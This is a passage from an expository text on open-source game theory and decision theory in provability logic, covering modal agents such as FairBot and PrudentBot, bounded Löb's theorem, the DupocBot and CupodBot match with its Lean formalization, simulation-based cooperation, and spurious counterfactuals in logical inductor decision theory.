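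The algorithm is extremely slow. Each day it tries one list of prices after another and, for each list, checks the combined trader's gain under every possible combination of truth values. If the combined trader deals in 100 unrelated sentences, each list requires checking 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations. A trader that detects a useful pattern may also have little influence at first. The hundredth trader does nothing until day 100, when all its copies together start with budgets worth about 10^(−30) dollars. It must make large profits relative to its budget before it can noticeably affect the prices.

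The algorithm also has no means of directing its computing time to particular questions. An agent facing an urgent choice would want to concentrate on the few sentences that matter for that choice. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

It is also hard to see how a particular piece of evidence changes a particular price. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of their work, that the updating mechanism is not very transparent. A reasoner can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to move a probability after each observation. A logical inductor's prices change as traders gain and lose money, and no comparably simple rule describes the result. By contrast, a short table of truth values is often enough to work out what a modal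 agent does and why.

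## What provability logic cannot express

A modal agent's behavior fits in a short table because GL, the language used to define it, is very small. Whether GL is enough for a general theory of decision depends on what it cannot express and on whether a richer language would do better on the problems where modal agents fail.

### Chance, time and experience

GL cannot express degrees of belief. Suppose one action pays $100 unless a die lands on six, and another pays $1 for certain. Let a sentence that PA has no axioms about represent the die roll. PA proves that the second action pays $1 but cannot prove that the first pays $100, so modal UDT takes the $1. One could list "a five-in-six chance of $100" as an outcome and rank it above $1, but the probability would then come from whoever described the problem, not from GL. Modal UDT also uses only the order of the outcomes, so it cannot weigh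 the size of a gain against its probability.

Provability logic also cannot express randomized actions, because a modal agent's action is a sentence with a fixed truth value. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Game theorists recommend that each player choose at random with equal chances. Modal agents cannot do this, so in any given pair, the same agent loses every time they play. Barasz and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning among their open problems and expect it to bring in randomized strategies, along with the difficulties of bargaining.

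□A is true whenever A has a proof, however long. No formula of GL can therefore describe an agent that gives up after an hour, or one that prefers a quick decision to a slightly better one. Barasz and colleagues deliberately left out running time because theorems about programs that call each other would otherwise depend on delicate bounds on proof length.

GL also has no way to generalize from past cases. Even if PA proves that an opponent cooperated in every earlier round, it does not follow that the opponent will cooperate in the next one. PA can even prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself.

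### Statements about all agents

Let A(x) be the statement "the number x does not encode a PA proof of a contradiction". PA can check any particular number, so if PA is consistent, it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. But "A(x) holds for every x" states that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The principle that fails here is the Barcan formula,

∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x),

where ∀x means "for every x". The converse, □∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(x), is valid for provability, as *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) notes.

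Decision theorists often need general statements. For example, calling a program unexploitable makes a claim about every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues suggest an agent that cooperates with Y if some formal system proves both that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates with the agent. GL cannot define this agent, because a modal agent's formula can mention only a finite list of third parties.

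The obvious remedy is to add quantifiers ("for every", "there is") to GL. After Solovay's theorem, logicians hoped that GL together with the ordinary rules for quantifiers would capture everything PA can prove about its own provability in this larger language. De Almeida Borges and Joosten (2021), in *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*, describe how the hope failed:

- Franco Montagna found a principle that is always provable in PA but does not follow from these rules.
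- Sergei Artemov proved that no formula of arithmetic can even define the set of quantified principles that are true under every reading.
- Valery Vardanyan and Vann McGee independently proved that the set of quantified principles that PA proves under every reading is Π⁰₂-complete. This means that deciding membership in the set is as hard as any question of the form "for every x, is there a y with a certain checkable property?"

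If the logic had a complete and computable axiom system, a computer could list all its theorems. No computer can list a Π⁰₂-complete set, so the logic has no such system. Vardanyan also showed that the result holds for formulas with a single one-place predicate and no □ inside another □. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended it from PA to most other theories of arithmetic.

These results do not prevent an agent from using general statements. PA can still prove that a particular program is unexploitable, and an agent can search for that proof. But the mechanical method that determines the outcome of any match between modal agents does not extend to agents defined with quantifiers. Someone would have to find the proofs for those agents case by case, with no guarantee that the search would end.

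Some smaller languages avoid the problem. Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze showed that the fragment with only one variable is decidable. De Almeida Borges and Joosten found a decidable system with any number of variables, called QRC₁, by dropping "not", "or", "if … then" and □. It keeps "and", "for every" and a symbol for consistency. Nedeljković (2026) reports in *A Sequent Calculus for the Quantified Reflection Calculus QRC1* that checking whether one of its formulas follows from another is NP-complete, which is a low complexity for a logic with quantifiers. But QRC₁ is of little use for defining agents, because FairBot's rule needs □ and PrudentBot's also needs "if … then".

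One can also quantify over whole sentences instead of numbers. Each action in a match between modal agents reduces to a sentence without variables. In *On Propositional Quantifiers in Provability Logic*, Artemov and Beklemishev (1993) proved that an algorithm can decide every statement that quantifies over these sentences, but its running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If the statements may also contain one variable that stands for an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic, no algorithm can decide them all. General claims about modal opponents are therefore decidable in principle, but deciding them would take impractically long, and the method does not extend to arbitrary programs.

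### No modal agent is best

No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, some opponent defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Luca Anderlini and David Canning had proved similar results for Turing machines that read each other's code. The opponent that defects only against X has to recognize X's source code, which a modal agent cannot do, so there might still be a best player among modal agents. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to this.

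The first comes from an opponent called TrollBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

[TrollBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(DB) = C].

No modal agent can get the highest possible score against both DefectBot and TrollBot. The highest possible score against DefectBot is 1, which an agent gets by defecting. If an agent does this, PA does not prove that it cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects and the agent gets at most 1 against TrollBot too. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, and an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot gets 3. PA proves that this agent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it. PA also proves that TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the agent defects against TrollBot.

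The same trick works against any modal agent. If X and Y act differently toward some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. A useful definition of "best" must therefore allow for opponents that punish an agent for doing well against others.

Matches between modal agents can also fail to reveal a weakness. JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It acts exactly like FairBot toward every opponent, so no modal agent can treat the two differently, and none can exploit JustBot. But a non-modal program can cooperate with FairBot's exact source code and defect against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it and gets 0. A ranking based only on modal opponents would rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, although only FairBot is safe from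 exploitation.

The last obstacle is that a modal agent has limited powers of prediction. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Writing □^K⊥ for ⊥ with K boxes in front, and W for WaitFairBot_K, the definition is

[W(X) = C] ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → [X(W) = C]).

When K is 0, WaitFairBot₀ cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates. FairBot's rule is the same without the consistency condition. PA is consistent, but it cannot prove this, so it cannot prove that WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with anyone. FairBot therefore defects against WaitFairBot₀. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 does better, as the level-by-level method shows.

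| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settled action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with WaitFairBot₀ | true | false | false | false | defects |
| WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with FairBot | false | true | false | false | defects |
| FairBot with PA+1 cooperates with WaitFairBot₀ | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with FairBot with PA+1 | false | true | true | true | cooperates |

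The FairBot with PA+1 fails in turn against WaitFairBot₁. In general, any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough:

1. The condition that PA+K is consistent is false at levels 0 to K, so at those levels WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, just like DefectBot.
2. X's action at level K depends only on what its opponent does at lower levels. X therefore treats WaitFairBot_K at level K as it treats DefectBot. If K is large enough for X's action against DefectBot to have settled, X defects.
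3. PA+K proves only sentences that are true at level K and every level above it. So PA+K does not prove that X cooperates, and WaitFairBot_K defects.

This obstacle depends on the restriction to modal agents, which must fix the strength of their proof system before their opponent is known. An ordinary program could read K from its opponent's source code and then search for proofs in PA+(K+1).

Barasz and colleagues leave open the possibility of a useful definition of "best". They suggest that small changes to the framework, such as allowing quantifiers over agents, might remove some of the obstacles.

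### Problems aimed at one theory

TrollBot may seem unfair because it judges an agent by how that agent treats someone else. Provably extensional decision problems are fair in that agents who act alike get the same outcome. But drnickbone, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that every decision theory does badly on some fair problem. Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem about modal decision theories and called the problems "evil".

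Take any modal decision theory T, and suppose for simplicity that there are two actions, left and right. Fallenstein's construction then works as follows:

1. Let b be the action that T takes in this very problem.
2. Pay the agent $5 if its action is the same as b, and $10 if it is different.
3. The definition of b is circular, because the problem depends on b. But T refers to the outcome only inside a □, so the modal fixed-point theorem gives a unique solution.
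4. The agent's own action appears only outside the □, so the problem is provably extensional.

When T faces this problem, its action is b by definition, so it gets $5. An agent that always takes the other action gets $10.

For example, let T be modal UDT based on PA, and suppose it considers left before right. Let b now be the sentence "T takes left". PA proves that T gets $5 whatever it does, so it proves "if I take left, I get $10" only if it proves that T does not take left. This condition is □¬b, and if it holds, T takes left. Otherwise, T takes right if PA proves "if I take right, I get $10", which happens only if □b holds. If neither condition holds, T turns to the $5 outcome and takes left. So

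b ↔ □¬b ∨ ¬□b.

This sentence is true at level 0, false at level 1 and true from level 2 onward. Modal UDT takes left and gets $5, while an agent that always takes right gets $10.

A stronger proof system solves this particular problem. PA+2 rules out levels 0 and 1, so it proves that the PA-based agent takes left. Modal UDT based on PA+2 can therefore prove that taking right pays $10, so it takes right. This does not contradict the theorem, because the problem targets the PA-based agent. The agent based on PA+2 has its own evil problem, which a still stronger system can solve.

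This suggests a defense of modal UDT. A rival that works out the winning action must first work out what T does, so it must compute for longer than T. If T had been told what the rival would do, T could have done just as well. An agent that always takes right needs no calculation, but it wins only because this problem happens to reward right. On this view, the evil problem tests computing power or luck, and losing it does not show that T chooses badly. This defense fits the result that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival whose action and outcome it can prove.

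The difficulty does not depend on provability logic. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) takes an arbitrary decision theory, which he calls XDT, and constructs a problem for it. You may take one of two boxes. You know that the transparent box contains $1,000, and that the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise.

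- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and someone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and someone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty. Someone who takes the transparent box is sure of $1,000, but a follower of XDT may end up with nothing.

This problem is hard to dismiss as unfair. Some available choice is always better than one that XDT permits. The payoff depends only on what the chooser picks, and whoever fills the boxes doesn't need to know which theory the chooser follows. The boxes have the same contents for everyone, so defenders of XDT can't argue, as defenders of taking both boxes can in Newcomb's problem, that the people who get more do so because they were offered more.

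Skalse considers two better replies. One is that followers of XDT and of a rival theory do not face the same problem because, if they know which theory they follow, they give different probabilities to what is in the opaque box given each choice. But this reply would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where people who know their own theory can predict their choice and so infer what is in the boxes.

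The other reply is that XDT may be right to recommend the transparent box. Its followers then get $1,000, whereas they would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. However, the rival who takes the opaque box does not seem to be making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory one already accepts, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that XDT's followers and the rival face different problems.

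Randomizing does not provide a general escape. An agent that tosses a coin the problem cannot observe does no worse on average in Fallenstein's two-action problem than an agent that always takes left or always takes right. But drnickbone had already described a version for such agents. A predictor works out which of ten boxes a follower of the theory is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie, and puts $1,000,000 in that box. The theory's best policy is to take each box with equal probability, which gives its followers a 10% chance of the money. Someone who always takes box 1 is certain to get it. (If the predictor broke ties at random, everyone would have a 10% chance.)

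Evil problems show that we can't expect any decision theory to match or beat every rival on every fair problem, so they are no reason to prefer another tool to provability logic.

### Problems that predict by proof

In an evil problem, the payoff depends directly on what the agent does. Problems where the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent's action pose a different difficulty for modal theories. They need not be provably extensional, so the optimality theorem does not cover them.

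Fallenstein gives an example based on the five-and-ten problem. Taking right pays $5. Taking left pays $10, or nothing if PA proves that the agent does not take left. Since PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that does take left, so an agent that always takes left gets $10.

Modal UDT based on PA takes right, as the first row of the table shows, because PA cannot prove "if I take left, I get $10". Let L be the sentence "the agent takes left". At level 0, every □ statement is true, so the agent takes the first action it considers, which is left. But "PA proves ¬L" is also true at level 0, so left pays nothing there, and this one level is enough to make the statement about the $10 unprovable.

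| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settled action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, for modal UDT based on PA | true | false | false | false | takes right |
| L, for modal UDT based on PA+1 | true | true | true | true | takes left |

PA proves "if I take left, I get nothing", because level 0 is the only level at which the agent takes left. The agent judges left by what would happen if PA were inconsistent.

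Modal UDT based on PA+1 ignores level 0, so it takes left and gets $10. But the same problem recurs if left instead pays nothing when PA+1 proves that the agent does not take it. Modal UDT based on PA+1 then takes right and gets $5.

For another pair of problems, no choice of axioms helps. Each has a good outcome and a bad one:

- **Problem 1:** The outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes left.
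- **Problem 2:** The outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes right.

Getting the good outcome requires taking left at every level in Problem 1 and right at every level in Problem 2. Either problem is easy to solve alone, by always taking the required action, but no modal decision theory solves both. A modal theory's action depends only on □ statements, which are all true at level 0 in both problems, so at that level it takes the same action in both.

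The proof covers every modal theory, including modal UDT with any extra axioms that GL can express. A stronger predictor does not help either. If the predictor uses PA+n, both outcomes are good at every level from 0 to n. A modal theory's action at level n depends only on the outcomes at lower levels, so at level n it takes the same action in both problems. Since level n affects what PA+n can prove, the theory still fails at least one problem.

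Unlike the evil problems, this pair defeats modal theories because of a restriction in provability logic. An ordinary deterministic program can solve both by reading the problem's source code and choosing left for Problem 1 and right for Problem 2. PA can verify each choice by tracing a short computation, so the outcome is good both times. A modal theory cannot do this because its choice depends only on what is provable about the outcome, not on how the problem is written. The same restriction lets FairBot cooperate with programs written in other languages.

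## Proof search with limited computing power

The original FairBot needs an unlimited search for proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that FairBots still cooperate with each other when proof length is limited, although the simple method for working out the outcome of any match no longer works. Cooperation by proof had seemed to depend on unlimited computing power, which was one reason to prefer logical inductors.

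### FairBot with a limit

Critch measures the length of a proof in symbols rather than lines, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. The notation □ₖA means "A has a proof of at most k symbols", and FairBotₖ is FairBot with its search limited to such proofs. There are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols, so the search always ends.

If k is very small, FairBotₖ defects against everyone, because not even the simplest proof fits within the limit. With a larger k, it cooperates with CooperateBot. Two copies of FairBotₖ also cooperate with each other when k is large enough, but this is harder to see. Neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to reach the limit and fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

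The original form of Löb's theorem does not show that FairBotₖ will find a proof of cooperation, because it does not bound the proof's length. Any proof about FairBotₖ has to mention k, so the proof might grow as k grows and always be too long for FairBotₖ to find.

### Löb's theorem with proof lengths

Let S be the proof system that the agents use, such as PA or an extension of it. Critch requires that S can represent every computable function, that it can write the number k in about log k symbols (as binary notation does), and that its proofs may introduce abbreviations. He also requires a computable function e that bounds the length of checking a proof inside S. If A has a proof of at most k symbols, then "A has a proof of at most k symbols" must have a proof of at most e(k) symbols. S must be able to prove this implication, which gives a version of the third Löb condition with bounds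 on proof length.

**Bounded Löb's theorem (Critch).** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than e(C × log k) for every constant C. Suppose S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. Then there is a threshold such that S proves p(k) for every k above it.

The logarithm appears because a general proof about all k has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the symbols needed to write k down. Writing a trillion takes only 40 binary digits, so the proof's length grows far more slowly than the limit.

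The argument adds a symbol count to the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that f(k) grows faster than e(g(k)).

1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a statement ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then S can prove that this proof exists, using at most e(g(k)) symbols.
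3. Combining the two proofs with the equivalence in step 1 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is g(k) + e(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) once k is large.
4. By the theorem's hypothesis, p(k) then holds. So S proves, for all large k, "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". This is ψ(k) itself.
5. S therefore has a single proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds about log k symbols, so for large k the result has at most g(k) symbols.
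6. Steps 4 and 5 together give p(k).

Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. S can prove this from the program's code, so the hypothesis holds with f(k) = k. The growth condition also holds if e is a polynomial, and Critch expects e to be linear for practical proof systems. So two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate for every k above some threshold.

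Critch's more general result covers programs that differ in their code and their limits. A longer opponent takes more symbols to describe, so he lets the limit rise with the length of the opponent's source code. The result applies to any two families of programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof within this limit that the opponent cooperates. If the limit rises fast enough, members of the two families cooperate with each other once both their parameters exceed a common threshold.

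The result raises a difficulty for *causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. What one computer prints has no effect on the other, so causal reasoning favors printing "defect" to get a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so a payoff of 3 is impossible.

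### Two programs that differ in their default

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) compared two programs with the same limit k. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is another name for the bounded FairBot. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it.

The outcome can depend on the proof length limit. A proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 symbols, so a CupodBot with a limit of 10 cooperates with it and gets 0. A CupodBot with a limit of a billion symbols, or roughly 200,000 pages, finds the proof and defects.

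If S is sound, no opponent exploits DupocBot, and CupodBot never exploits anyone. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other while two DupocBots cooperate, even though CupodBot looks like the more generous program. Critch and colleagues conclude that companies and other institutions that cooperate only because they do not understand each other may start to defect once they can inspect each other's rules, so they should adopt a policy like DupocBot's before that happens.

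The argument also works for programs that act at random. Suppose each of two programs searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, both programs find the proof. If q is 0.99, they both cooperate at least 98% of the time.

A limit on proof length does not protect a program from spurious counterfactuals. Critch and colleagues also describe a program, meant to pre-empt exploitation, that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against every opponent. A short proof that the program defects needs only a small extension to prove the conditional, because it shows that the "if" part is false. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect,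 so by bounded Löb's theorem it does defect. The naive agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the 5 for the same reason.

### Why a failed search is harder to reason about

When a search finds a proof of m symbols, S can prove that the search succeeds by checking that proof, which takes at most e(m) symbols. Proving that a search fails requires ruling out every string of up to k symbols, and a proof that goes through them one by one is exponentially long in k.

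A cleverer proof may be shorter, but no general method can certify every failed search within the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

1. Suppose such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so S has proved something false. Since S is sound, there is no such proof.
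2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. "AntiBot defects" is now true, and it follows at once from the failure of the search. But by step 1 it has no proof of at most k symbols.

If a program cooperates by default, its opponent must prove that the program's proof search fails in order to prove that the program cooperates. Löb's theorem does not help with this, because it applies to statements whose own proof would make them true.

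### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same large limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With unlimited searches, the level-by-level method would confirm this in a few lines. Let p mean that DupocBot cooperates and q that CupodBot cooperates.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settled action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
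| DupocBot: p ↔ □q | true | false | false | false | defects |
| CupodBot: q ↔ ¬□¬p | false | true | true | true | cooperates |

The method works because GL ignores proof length. Critch and colleagues list a version of GL that tracks it among their open problems, so they could not settle the bounded match this way.

Another argument relies on symmetry, though the symmetry is not exact. DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, so they should take opposite actions. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because CupodBot would then exploit it, so DupocBot should defect and CupodBot should cooperate. However, exchanging the two actions in the programs' code does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a statement about 0 may have a shorter proof than the same statement about 1. One program's search could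 then succeed while the other's reached its limit on proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their S is PA with two new constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. S includes this axiom in both orders. Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the exchanged statement with exactly the same number of symbols, because the constants do not appear in the axioms of PA, the exchange turns each version of the new axiom into the other, and the rules of logic apply to all constants in the same way.

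A sentence about DupocBot has to refer to its code number. If that number were written as an ordinary numeral, exchanging the two constants would leave it unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built names that contain both constants, so that exchanging the constants turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

The match then comes out as follows, for any limit k:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". CupodBot looks for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot".
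2. Exchanging the actions turns the first statement into the second. Either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
3. If both did, CupodBot would defect, although S had proved that it cooperates. Since S is sound, this is impossible.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

Unlike the results that use bounded Löb's theorem, this one has no threshold. It settles the conjecture for this system, but the argument does not carry over to a system that represents the actions by fixed numbers. The new constants do not let S prove anything about ordinary arithmetic that PA cannot, so the choice to use them affects the lengths of proofs rather than what is provable.

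### What the Lean formalization checks

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean 4 to formalize the system S, the length of its proofs, the programs and the outcomes. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It leaves no proof unfinished and assumes no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but Lean's kernel checks every proof. Readers still have to trust an existing library of formalized logic and judge whether ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, mean what they should.

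Lean checks proofs about what the programs would do instead of running them, since their searches would take far too long. The twelve programs in the main set have 78 possible matches, counting each program against itself. Lean confirms a definite outcome in 69 of them, including DupocBot against CupodBot.

More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, proves one assumption behind bounded Löb's theorem, that S can verify its own proofs with limited resources. Critch and colleagues assumed that the resources needed grow in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires S to verify proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and any polynomial in log k is smaller than k when k is large enough.

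### The question about short consistency proofs

The other nine matches have two or more possible outcomes, depending on whether a certain statement has a short enough proof. In one of them, DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. DupocBot's code is different, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails. Otherwise, it defects and gets 3.

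For any number n, let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S cannot prove its own consistency outright, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because that requires only a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. If ε were 1/2, for example, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols. The unresolved matches turn on this question:

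**Does S prove Con(n) in about n symbols?**

If DupocBot finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, a few more lines turn that proof into a proof of Con(n), with n only slightly below k and the total length only slightly above k. So if S has no such short consistency proofs, DupocBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues assume that it defects when they need a single outcome, and they repeat their calculations assuming that it cooperates.

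The question also affects PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues built one that applies the same limit to both its tests. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. But to cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove within the limit that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot. Without short consistency proofs, this PrudentBot and DupocBot defect against each other, and so do two copies of this PrudentBot. The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by running its DefectBot test in PA+1. In Duclaux and colleagues' framework, every program searches in the same system, so the only remedy is to raise the limit for that test.

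### How large the limit must be

Bounded Löb's theorem guarantees that a threshold for k exists but does not give its value. Two FairBots that cooperated only once k had a hundred digits would be of no practical use. Even for a proof of only log₂ k symbols, the degree-16 bound on the work of verifying it is (log₂ k)^16, which falls below k only once k passes about 3 × 10^32. The actual work may be far less.

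Levine turns this into an open problem. Suppose S proves □P → P in k symbols. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. How long can the shortest proof of P be, as a function of k and the length of P? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let a designer work out how much proof search two programs need. Levine suggests starting with one proof system and calculating a value of k above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. This involves showing that S can prove the comparisons between proof lengths that Critch's argument uses. An easier first step is to run bounded searches in a weak system for two simple programs and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Levine also asks whether that value grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

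Critch and colleagues' programs are also slow, because they look for proofs by trying every string in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, so even a proof that fits on a page would take far too long to find. The known algorithm for logical inductors is also far too slow to use. Both tools therefore give agents that are computable in principle, but neither yet gives one that can finish its reasoning in a reasonable time.

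### Simulating the opponent

Caspar Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot (2019) simulates its opponent instead of relying on proofs or a logical inductor's prices. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the resulting action. When two such programs play each other, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations and otherwise starts another run. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 100 runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the first, so the two programs always cooperate.

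The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε, so with ε at 1% it gets 0.99 on average, where FairBot would get 1. DefectBot gets 1.02 on average, much less than the 2 an opponent would get by cooperating, so an opponent has no incentive to switch to DefectBot.

Oesterheld also described a more general program that borrows a strategy from repeated games. With probability ε it acts as it would in the first round. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and responds as if the simulated action were the opponent's previous move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study which equilibria programs of this kind can sustain. Programs that compare source code can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself, but they are as fragile as CliqueBot.

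Levine reports that proponents of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than the argument from Löb's theorem. Oesterheld also argues that it takes less computation than searching for proofs. Simulation avoids the difficulty with failed searches. Running CupodTrollBot's code to the end shows that it cooperates, without a proof that the search inside it fails. But this requires running that whole search, so a simulation is never faster than the opponent it runs. A proof can establish what a program will do without tracing every step.

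Critch and colleagues reply that proof search can be made faster than mutual simulation, because the search need not go through proofs in alphabetical order. If two DupocBots try the known proof of their cooperation first, both stop almost immediately. But the proof depends on how the two programs are written, so this works best when their designers have agreed on a standard. The programs have to search more if they may differ more. Critch and colleagues conjecture that with the search heuristics of existing proof assistants, two DupocBots could find their proofs and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They leave open how different the two programs could be.

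## How an agent judges actions it does not take

Modal UDT handles the five-and-ten problem because its search starts with the best outcome. LIDT does not search for proofs, so spurious proofs cannot affect it. But it still has to estimate the value of actions it does not take, and it does this by conditioning on false sentences. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that a logical inductor can go on misjudging an untaken action forever, so replacing proofs with prices does not remove spurious counterfactuals.

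### The five-and-ten problem at a logical inductor's prices

Each day an agent takes either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. Its utility Uₙ is 0.5 if it takes the 5 and 1 if it takes the 10. The agent follows LIDT, which takes the 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) and otherwise takes the 10. Garrabrant described a logical inductor whose prices lead the agent to end up taking the 5, so one cannot prove, as one would hope, that the agent ends up taking the 10 with every logical inductor.

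Provability induction does not rule this out. PA proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets $10" for every day n, so the price of that sentence tends to 1, and the price of "the agent takes the 10 and does not get $10" tends to 0. But if the agent never takes the 10, the price of "the agent takes the 10" also tends to 0. The conditional price is then a ratio of two prices that both tend to 0, and the theorem does not constrain that ratio. Suppose the prices on some late day are as follows.

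| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the 10 | 0.10 cents |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets $10 | 0.01 cents |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets nothing | 0.09 cents |

All three sentences are false, and each price is within a tenth of a cent of the correct value. Yet the price of "the agent gets $10", conditional on taking the 10, is 0.01 / 0.10, or 10 cents. This makes the expected payoff of taking the 10 $1, so the agent takes the 5.

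The harm comes from prices that are tiny but positive. If the price of the sentence "the agent takes the 10" were exactly 0, the ratio would be 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Under the convention that sets such a conditional price to 1, taking the 10 would look as good as possible and the agent would take it, much as if it followed the chicken rule.

### Conditional contracts

One would expect some trader to profit by correcting the ratio. The natural way to try is a conditional contract, a bet that counts only if its condition turns out true. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To buy a contract on φ given ψ at price p, it buys one share in "φ and ψ" and sells p shares in ψ. When p is the conditional price, the two trades cost nothing in total. The result depends on ψ:

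- If ψ is false, both kinds of share are worthless, and the trader neither gains nor loses.
- If ψ and φ are both true, the trader collects $1 and owes p, so it gains 1 − p.
- If ψ is true and φ is false, the trader owes p.

At the prices above, a trader can pay 10 cents for a contract on "the agent gets $10", given that the agent takes the 10. To do so, the trader buys a share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10" for 0.01 cents and sells a tenth of a share in "the agent takes the 10" for 0.01 cents. If the agent took the 10, the trader would gain 90 cents. But the agent takes the 5, so the contract is void and the trader gains nothing for being right.

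### One wealthy trader

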